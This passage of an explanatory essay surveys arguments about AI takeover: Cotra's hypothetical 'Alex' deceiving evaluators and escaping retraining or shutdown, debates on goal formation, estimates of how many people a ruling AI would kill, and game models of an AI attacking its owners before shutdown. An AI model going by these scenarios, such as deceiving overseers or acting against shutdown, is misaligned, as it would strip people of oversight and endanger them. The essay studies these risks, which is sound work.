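Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and people soon lose track of what the copies are doing. If Alex wants reward, it can now get the maximum forever by seizing control of whatever determines its reward. If it wants something else, it can pursue that more freely once people can no longer retrain it or shut it down. Cotra points out that Alex has generalized well in this story, because it is still doing what earned it reward in training. She therefore expects this risk to grow as systems get better at generalizing.

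She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can and take only basic precautions, and if this kind of training is enough to make a system like Alex. She doesn't claim that companies will be so reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares give less weight to such conditions because they think the goals of systems built with current methods are hard for researchers to predict or shape.

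### Why some concern for people might not be enough

An AI trained to be helpful might well care about people to some extent. Proponents of the argument doubt that this would protect anyone once the AI became very powerful. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out just one can ruin the result. For example, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

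The more options a system can search through, the more likely it is to find one that scores very well on what it values and very badly on what it leaves out. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI assistant for a great television at a great price. A weak assistant would compare shops, while a more capable one could also lie to the seller or exploit a security flaw in the shop's website. A slight dislike of lying might not outweigh a large discount. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of resources, an agent that cares a little about a region still strips it of resources when they are worth more elsewhere.

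Cotra isn't reassured by the fact that people often resist this kind of temptation by following moral rules, or that very few people are psychopaths. She argues that a group that did not share Alex's values would control it almost completely, and that humans in that position would not have to be psychopaths to revolt. Alex might even follow rules of its own, such as keeping the harm to bystanders low, and still take over. This reply assumes that human control would frustrate something Alex wanted badly. If Alex mostly wanted what its developers wanted, it would have little reason to revolt. And if it kept the harm low, it might disempower people without killing them.

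Carlsmith considers another way a flawed system might be safe. An AI that manages an electricity grid might wrongly want to supply only one of two towns. If developers had punished power-seeking in training, it might plan cleverly towards that goal without ever considering seizing power, in the same way that people rarely consider murder when they make plans. Carlsmith replies that murder wouldn't help most people get what they want, whereas the grid system would understand that power would help it and would have to keep ignoring this, which seems to him "a delicate dance". But he counts this step among the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. Karnofsky also finds his own arguments for this step less convincing than the rest of his case.

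### Agents that don't maximize anything

Cotra's Alex keeps looking for better ways to achieve its goals and takes the best one it finds. Katja Grace, who has run surveys of AI researchers, doubts that useful AI systems have to be like that. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she notes that no physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations would be intractable. Real systems fall on a range, with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that funds research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

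Grace thinks many useful systems could be closer to the thermostat. A household robot might keep a house tidy by following an enormous number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for a new way to make it tidier. A more sophisticated system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would make forecasts and strategic plans, but it wouldn't invent technology to control customers' brains, because people in that job don't do that.

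Customers might prefer such systems, too. If a near-maximizer with slightly wrong goals would destroy the world once it was powerful enough, a weaker one would presumably do many smaller things its owner didn't want. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Karnofsky, by contrast, expects demand for more aggressive AI. If one company used AI to plan, market and staff a wildly successful snack business, he thinks a rival would want AI that was more aggressive still. Tarsney also thinks people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Grace partly agrees. She thinks customers will probably buy more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage will fall on other people. She also says that humans may not be very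 strong maximizers, but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. But she objects that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards maximizing is, or how much of it a disaster would require. Reasons to expect some pressure don't settle these empirical questions.

She also argues that taking over the world looks pointless to a system that cares only about the next hour, just as someone who cares mostly about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People rarely have goals a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI systems that do. But a goal a few years away might be enough to motivate a takeover if taking over were quick, and Magma deliberately trains Alex to plan for long-term, open-ended goals because such planning is useful in research.

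### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad thinks this story assumes the system has a primitive understanding of instructions. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who pointed out in 2023 that language models understand morality quite well. In Thorstad's view, this makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded request.

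To illustrate the point, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do if it were superintelligent and its only goal were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, and it refused because that would cause unnecessary harm.

Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want, but he thinks the difficulty lies in getting them to pursue it for its own sake. People can understand what evolution selected for without adopting it as their goal. Biologists, for example, know that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet they use birth control like everyone else. Cotra's Alex would also give Thorstad excellent answers, since it has to know what people want to win their approval.

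The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4o cares about patients, since a model that had merely learned which answers evaluators like would also refuse to give them tumours. It is also weak evidence because Thorstad's question named the harm and the answer had no consequences.

His first question is a better test because GPT-4o had to propose a plan before anyone mentioned tumours. This matters for agents in which a language model writes a plan and other software carries it out. If the model reliably writes decent plans when given real work, the agent will act decently, however we describe its motives. Tarsney cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini as arguing that such agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

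Thorstad's evidence counts against Russell's scenario of a literal-minded machine, but much less against a system like Alex, which would understand the request and pursue a different goal. GPT-4o had no realistic chance of taking over and nothing to gain in the conversation by writing a harmful plan. A more informative test would give a model something to gain from breaking a rule and good evidence that nobody would notice.

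Grace has an argument for optimism that covers what an AI cares about as well as what it knows. Image models learn human faces from examples, and the faces they produce almost never lack a nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget variety, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learned values from many examples probably wouldn't. The match would not have to be exact. People's values differ even after careful reflection, so a future run by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse for you than one run by other people.

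The analogy is weakest where the system has to choose, because an image model only has to produce typical faces, whereas an agent looks for the outcome that scores highest by its values. If the agent has learned a slightly wrong way of scoring outcomes, a thorough search may find the cases where the error is largest. How much this matters depends on how hard the agent searches, so Grace's point about maximizers also applies here. She also accepts an important exception for a system that only pretended to have the values its developers were aiming for, since it might have almost any values.

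### Whether a clever enough system would come to care

Müller and Cannon think a truly intelligent system would rethink its goals, so what it knows could affect what it cares about. They object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When it claims that a superintelligence would be out of human control, it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. But it also claims that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they find plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal.

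The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal was good, but argues that it would judge other goals by its current one. By that standard, keeping its current goal would nearly always be best, as Bostrom also predicted.

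Müller and Cannon ask why a system that wants only to win at the board game Go should be able to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that doing so is bad. Häggström replies that it can consider both thoughts. The second is false if "bad" means winning fewer games. It may well be true if "bad" means causing more suffering, but a system that cares only about Go has no reason to act on it.

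Häggström admits that his answer would fail if three philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that any such agent that knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical, but concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal like making paperclips. Thorstad's suggestion that moral learning would lead a superintelligence to prefer shutdown also needs something like the third claim, unless training had already made the system care about morality.

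People might not be safe even if all three claims were true. Bostrom considered the possibility that the correct morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to turn human bodies into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Häggström concludes that the possibility of all three claims being true makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

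### Counting the goals that training might produce

If intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, they have to come from training. Cotra thinks many goals would fit Alex's training equally well. Whether Alex wanted to help people or wanted almost anything else, it would have to play the training game to get the highest reward, so Magma would see the same behaviour. She considers a desire to help people more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips, because it would have earned reward early in training, before Alex understood its situation. But a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly would also have earned reward then, so she thinks it would be strange to expect helpfulness by default.

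In 2024, the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to arguments based on the number of possible goals, because the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs using a thousand photographs. Far more rules would label only those photographs correctly than would also work on new ones. If we judged by the number of rules, we would expect trained networks to fail on new photographs, but they usually do well. Training evidently favours some rules over others, and it may favour some goals over others too.

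One answer is that Belrose and Pope's example should count the possible settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers, rather than the rules those settings produce. Far more settings may produce a simple rule than a complicated one. That would explain why networks do well on new photographs, and it would mean a counting argument could still work if it counted settings. But it leaves open whether more settings produce an AI that wants to help people or one that wants something else. Listing possible goals can't answer this, because one goal might correspond to vastly more settings than another.

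Cotra's argument relies only partly on the number of possible goals. She also claims that Magma would reward deception wherever its evaluators were wrong, and Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't address that claim. The objection does weaken her inference from "training did not settle which goal Alex has" to "Alex probably doesn't want to help people". Cotra recognizes that the natural biases of training would decide the matter, and she thinks it unwise to bet that they are in our favour.

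Thorstad asks for a good argument that AI systems are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, and the arguments from training don't clearly provide one. Tarsney describes a weaker premise that still supports worry. If agents tend by default to seek power, developers would struggle to be very confident, before first deploying a new system, that they had trained the tendency out. He isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because alignment may not turn out to be hard. But if a system able to take over had a 5% chance of trying to, releasing it would be extremely dangerous even though it probably wouldn't try.

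## Whether an AI already in control would kill people or spare them

If AI systems have taken control, whether anyone survives depends on the systems' goals and how much they would have to give up to keep people alive.

Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI in control would kill people, although neither thinks the answer makes much difference to how bad a takeover would be. Christiano's figures imply about a 50% chance of mass death after a takeover, but he says that a 10% chance would also be unacceptably high. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Anyone who tells people that they will almost certainly be killed therefore needs good grounds.

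### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the life on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. With this energy, the AI could build its first space probes sooner and reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

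The Sun and the asteroids offer far more than this, but an indifferent AI would still burn the biosphere if it gained energy by doing so, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Taking only the Sun's energy would also kill everyone, because Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere.

Christiano thinks pollution and heat are a more likely cause of death than either of these, because factories that multiply as fast as possible would wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. Soares similarly said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AI systems use the world's resources and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

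Killing people would also stop them from building a rival superintelligence. The AI could watch everyone forever instead, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using little more energy than the person's own body uses. If that is right, the risk of a rival gives an AI in full control only a weak reason to kill. The reason would be much stronger for an AI that did not yet have full control.

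Soares disputes the common argument that an AI might spare people because humans haven't killed all the cows. He says that humans can't yet turn the materials in a cow into something they would rather have, and that the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. He accepts that an AI that liked humans in the same way would spare them. But he thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

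### What it would cost to spare them

Christiano complained that Soares had not said how much the AI would gain by killing people. His own guess is between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. Keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year, and a few galaxies would become unreachable in that time. The fraction is tiny because the AI would be planning over billions of years, and a month is less than a ten-billionth of a billion years.

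For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano notes that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers they barely care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that cared this little about people might still spare them, but even a very slight preference for getting rid of people could lead it to kill them.

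In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt thinks the AI could probably preserve Earth using less than a billionth of its long-run resources. Moving people into shelters and letting the oceans boil would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software, known as uploading, might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore keep them alive but not preserve the world they know.

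### Why a cheap gift still needs a motive

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire who had about $170 billion at the time, giving you $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he has some reason to.

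Yudkowsky was answering people who thought superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. His argument works against them, because an AI would still need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. He also points out that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Christiano could accept all of this. He claims that the AI would probably have some slight reason to spare people, and that the small share of resources matters only because it would make a slight reason enough.

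Some people hope that trade would supply the reason. They appeal to the economic principle of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
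| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The calculation compares trading with leaving the other country alone and omits what Freedonia could gain by conquest. If Freedonia could save five hours by seizing Sylvania's land, that would be better for it than trading. The calculation also assumes that Sylvania's workers stay alive whatever they earn. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Similarly, people could offer a superintelligence something of value and still produce less with their sunlight than it could.

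A promise from the AI would not help much either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word once people could not punish it.

### Traces of human values

The AI might spare people because it cares about them a little. Christiano argues for this in an exchange with Soares, reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024). By "kindness" he means a willingness to spend some resources on giving weak creatures what they want, simply because they exist. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on this. Someone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore predicting that it would be a million times less kind than humans, the only highly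 intelligent species anyone has observed.

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of human history, such as early humans' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict what others would do. He concluded that a mind without this history would almost certainly not be kind. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things made humans kinder, there are probably many ways for a mind to become slightly kind. AI systems have their own ways of becoming kind, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for treating people well. But he is persuaded by one opposing argument, that evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become cleverer. If kindness reduced a system's reward, this later training might remove it.

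Soares replies that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and most of them would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, for instance, and only the most careful people would avoid wishing for something that ruined them. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human niceness depends on many details that would be different in a very different mind. Christiano thinks more ways of caring would leave people alive and well than Soares suggests. He argues that ordinary people who try to help someone will usually try something else if the person hates the help, and that noticing people don't want to be killed doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares moved somewhat towards the view that the AI would warp people into something it preferred instead of killing them.

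Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He thinks an AI might start out kind in roughly the human way but, after enough reflection, see no reason to favour existing people over better beings it could create. He suspects he would come to a similar view himself, though Christiano doubts that humans in general would.

Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems that learn from human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings, which might be a more reliable motive than affection. Such a system would not go out of its way to create humans, but it would avoid harming existing ones.

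Given Christiano's argument, it seems unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would not care about people at all. The argument can't support a precise probability, though, because humans are a single example and nobody knows how similar to them the relevant AI would be. An AI's imitation of kind people in training is also ambiguous evidence, since Cotra's Alex would imitate them just as well.

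### Payment from other civilizations

An AI that cared nothing for people might keep them alive to sell to aliens. If it spread through space, it might meet aliens who were glad that humans had survived and would pay the AI for sparing them. Some of those who take this idea seriously also raise the possibility of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other would respond. In principle, an AI could make such a bargain with a civilization it would never meet.

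Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care whether people are spared. Only a tiny fraction of them would have to offer the AI something in exchange, because sparing people would take so few of its resources. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guessed that about 60% of his hope that an AI would spare people comes from this kind of trade, and about 40% from the AI itself caring about them.

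A reader of the Redwood Research version objects that kind aliens would not be enough unless they minded the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it. Other buyers might want humans only as curiosities. One commenter argues that an AI that didn't yet know its customers would do best to store scans of everyone's brains, since it could revive people later for buyers who wanted them alive. Greenblatt answers that buyers who cared about people would probably care what those people wanted, and most people want to go on living in their bodies, which would take only slightly more resources. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brain scans to aliens, but he thinks most people would call that death.

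### The chance of being in a simulation

David Matolcsi proposes a more specific bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea back to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. It relies on the possibility that some civilizations like ours do succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their goals. Matolcsi suggests that they then do the following:

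1. They simulate many worlds in which a young AI has just taken over, in enough detail that the AI can't tell whether its world is real.
2. They watch what each AI does with its humans.
3. If it permanently commits itself to leaving them alive and free on Earth, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms the humans, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it gets at most a computer to run on.

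An AI that had really taken over would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose it values all planets equally and gives probability *p* to being in one. By sparing people, it gains 10*p* planets on average and loses 1 − *p*, because in the real world it gives up Earth. Sparing people is the better choice if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares doubts that enough civilizations succeed to help those that fail. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which humanity can succeed in some histories and fail in others. If success from here requires 75 lucky coincidences, each with a 50% chance, about one history in 40 billion trillion succeeds. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, they could not secure one star for the others. Matolcsi doesn't think success is that rare. He adds that the relevant histories could have separated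 from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

Soares also objects that the survivors would not know what an AI in another history wanted, and that they might prefer to use their planets for something else. The simulations largely solve the first problem, because the survivors can watch the AI and give it planets to use as it likes. Matolcsi replies to the second objection that he would give planets from his own share, and that only a few people would have to agree with him.

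The 9% threshold looks low, but to reach it the AI has to guess who might be simulating it and what they would reward. Matolcsi thinks this is an ordinary prediction problem for a capable AI. But the AI also has to take the argument seriously after it has taken over and before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. The bargain could therefore give some AI systems a reason to spare people, but it is hard to say how many systems.

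### When a slight motive is not enough

Even if an AI has a slight motive to keep people alive, it may not act on it. Greenblatt describes three ways this could happen:

- **Impatience.** The AI might care so much about the near future that a month's delay cost it far more than a millionth of what it valued. Like Grace, though, Greenblatt thinks such an AI would have less reason to take over in the first place.
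- **A race.** Several AI systems might compete for resources without being able to agree to slow down. Any system that stopped to protect people could then lose a large share to the others.
- **Error.** The AI might mildly want people to survive and never get round to doing anything about it. People and organizations are usually bad at pursuing very small goals that have nothing to do with their main work.

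Christiano thinks a race between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AI systems as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days earlier, but a single system may gain a great deal by getting a few days ahead of the others. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths becomes much weaker, and the outcome depends mostly on whether that one AI cares about people.

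A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about people might care more about the galaxy. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all their money on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

The reader of the Redwood Research version uses made-up numbers to describe an AI that would slow down to keep people alive. It scores each human death at −1 and each star it can use at +1,000. Killing eight billion people would lower its score as much as losing eight million stars, so it would spare them if that meant losing fewer stars than that. Our galaxy alone has about a hundred billion stars, so this AI would let everyone die if sparing them meant losing one such galaxy.

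Greenblatt replies that by an AI that cares, he means one that would give up a billionth of whatever it had, even after learning that its resources were enormous. He thinks humans often care in this way, since even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy. The commenter thinks this describes humans well but not AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. So Christiano's point that sparing people would take a tiny share of an AI's resources is reassuring only if the AI would give up more as its resources grew, or if it had something like a rule against killing people who already exist. An AI that simply added up the value of everything in the universe would need to care about people a good deal more.

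### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened and estimates how many people die. He counts someone as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent so that they become a very different person, but not if it uploads them and they would be content with that on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

He first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. This makes the chance that the AI has a slight motive and that it is enough about 70% (0.85 × 0.80), which leaves about a 30% risk. He then lowers this risk slightly because the AI might not want to expand quickly, and because there is perhaps a 30% chance that it cares much more about people, enough to spend over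 a thousandth of its resources on them. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might also want to kill people or remake them into something else, because humans feature heavily in its training and it could acquire odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because he expects an AI that reflected on such preferences to replace them with ones less specific to the people now alive. Finally, the AI might kill people to win or to secure its control. This could leave almost everyone alive or kill the majority.

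| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| A desire to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| Total | 24%, which he rounds to 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if expansion has not already killed everyone, so adding the three chances of extinction slightly overstates the total. Treating them as independent still gives about 22%.

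Greenblatt calculates the average death toll by adding the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he expects about 35% of people to die on average. This gives 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about 51%. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but it is close to what his figures for the three causes imply. Everyone dies in a quarter of the cases he imagines and nearly everyone lives in many of the others, so the 50% average isn't a prediction that half of humanity will die.

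He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and his estimates have changed. In an earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did, so about a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later edited the comment and lowered the first figure to about 20%.

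After publishing the notes, Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, but left the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. He gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to use a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for the AI to use that much, provided that the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and those conditions held, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But he says they are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings, so the chance should be lower on his own assumptions.

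The estimate depends most on that 85%. The reader with the made-up scores for deaths and stars put the chance of an AI caring even "a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15%. He gave about 1% to preferences from training, because he thought alignment good enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would also prevent a takeover. He gave another 1% to acausal trade with humans in other histories, and 5 to 10% to aliens. If 10 to 15% replaces the 85% and the chance of failure stays at 20%, a slight motive saves people from industrial expansion in only 8 to 12% of cases. Greenblatt's method would then give a result close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nearly everyone dies.

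### Levin's estimate

Greenblatt's estimate leaves a lot of room for outcomes in which a takeover kills some large part of humanity and spares the rest. John Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong, argued in 2026 that such outcomes are unlikely. He expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
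| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| More than 1% but less than 99% of people die | 8% |
| Less than 1% of people die | 63% |

From these figures he derives an average death toll of about 89%, given takeover. You get this result, (29 + 4) ÷ 37, if you count only the top two rows as takeovers and assume that about half of humanity dies in the middle one. That count excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 10 of the 63 points in the bottom row were such takeovers, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. Part of the gap between his 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may therefore come from what each of them counts as a takeover.

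They also disagree about how people would die. Levin doubts that people would just wait while factories boiled the oceans. He thinks they would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares societies to systems that keep damage under control until a defence fails, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals and the death rate jumps. He notes that among airliner accidents with at least one death, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

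The comparison with airliners is weak, since plagues and wars have often killed a large minority of a population and stopped there. Levin's last argument is more relevant to Greenblatt's calculation. He observes that when today's AI systems defy people, they have often slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and he expects some of this to persist in more advanced systems. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed it, and however few resources it would have needed to spare them.

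Levin's claim that people would fight back applies mainly before the AI has full control. Greenblatt assumes an AI with effectively all power, which people would have little means to resist. If the AI could still lose, it might kill people it would otherwise spare.

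## Whether an AI not yet in control would fight or bargain

While people can still resist, an AI that wants different things from them has a reason to attack first. Its owners could shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a newer system, and the longer it waits, the more chances they have. But a failed attack would probably leave the AI with nothing, and an AI that expects to grow stronger may prefer to wait. It might also get more of what it wants by making a deal than by fighting.

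*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, analyses the choice between fighting and bargaining as a game between humans and AI systems. According to *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a follow-up discussion, almost nobody else has modelled this choice formally. The game covers moderately powerful systems, which could do people great harm but might lose an all-out conflict. People can reliably control weaker systems, and stronger ones could reliably overpower everyone.

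### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back its right to switch the old one off. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore face opposition from far more people than its owner, and killing one chief executive, for example, would only bring reprisals. Salib and Goldstein conclude that either side, if it attacked, would try to disempower the other permanently. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

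They give the outcomes these values, counting shutdown and retraining as human attacks:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This makes mutual attack the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack, but neither can trust the other to stay peaceful, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

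Only the order of the payoffs matters. In particular, the payoff for attacking someone who would have left you alone has to be higher than the payoff for peace. If it were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would have a reason to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model assumes that a surprise attack would be very tempting and shows what would follow, so it can't be used to estimate how tempting one would be.

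### Why contracts might work where promises fail

One way to avoid a fight might be to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose, in Salib and Goldstein's model, that with these protections an obedient AI gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 if it fights, and the humans who exploit it get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave it alone. The arrangement is then stable because both sides do better by keeping to it.

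But such protection is fragile. It could not work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone, but there would be only 3,999 to share. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the protections would last, since humans would gain by withdrawing them.

A peace treaty would not help much either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make small contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

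Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in this new game, because an AI that expects people to attack should attack first. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI in the long run, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 1 in 1,000. If trade is worth 10,000, it should trade as long as that chance is below 5 in 6. Contracts therefore work much better when the gains from trade are large, or when people have already shown that they keep their bargains.

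The AI also has to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than attacking. A 0.1% chance after each trade that someone replaces the AI has the same effect. The numbers are arbitrary, but an AI that expects its owner to replace it soon has little reason to value years of future trade.

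Finally, people need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage would keep human work worth buying, but they accept that this holds only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for something it valued more. But if it were short of energy, it would not want to spend energy on keeping people alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply.

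They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general idea, but all the traders were human, and none could hope to manage without other people.

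### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that attacking would usually be a poor choice even for an AI with strange goals. People want food, housing and money, and most of them get these things by working and trading. He thinks they do so because the law lets people with conflicting goals pursue them without the losses that fighting brings, not because they share one another's goals. A society whose members did would hardly need criminal law. Trying to take over the world is risky, and a powerful AI could probably find a safer way to get what it wanted.

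Barnett also thinks that if people were weak enough to kill easily, they would pose little threat, which would give AI systems less reason to kill them. AI systems could become far richer than humans just by selling their work, and they would then have their own reasons to protect property. If a government seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would worry that they might be next. AI systems might have the same worry about seizing human property, because newer systems will eventually make them obsolete. Barnett expects people to live on investments and pensions, much as retired people do now.

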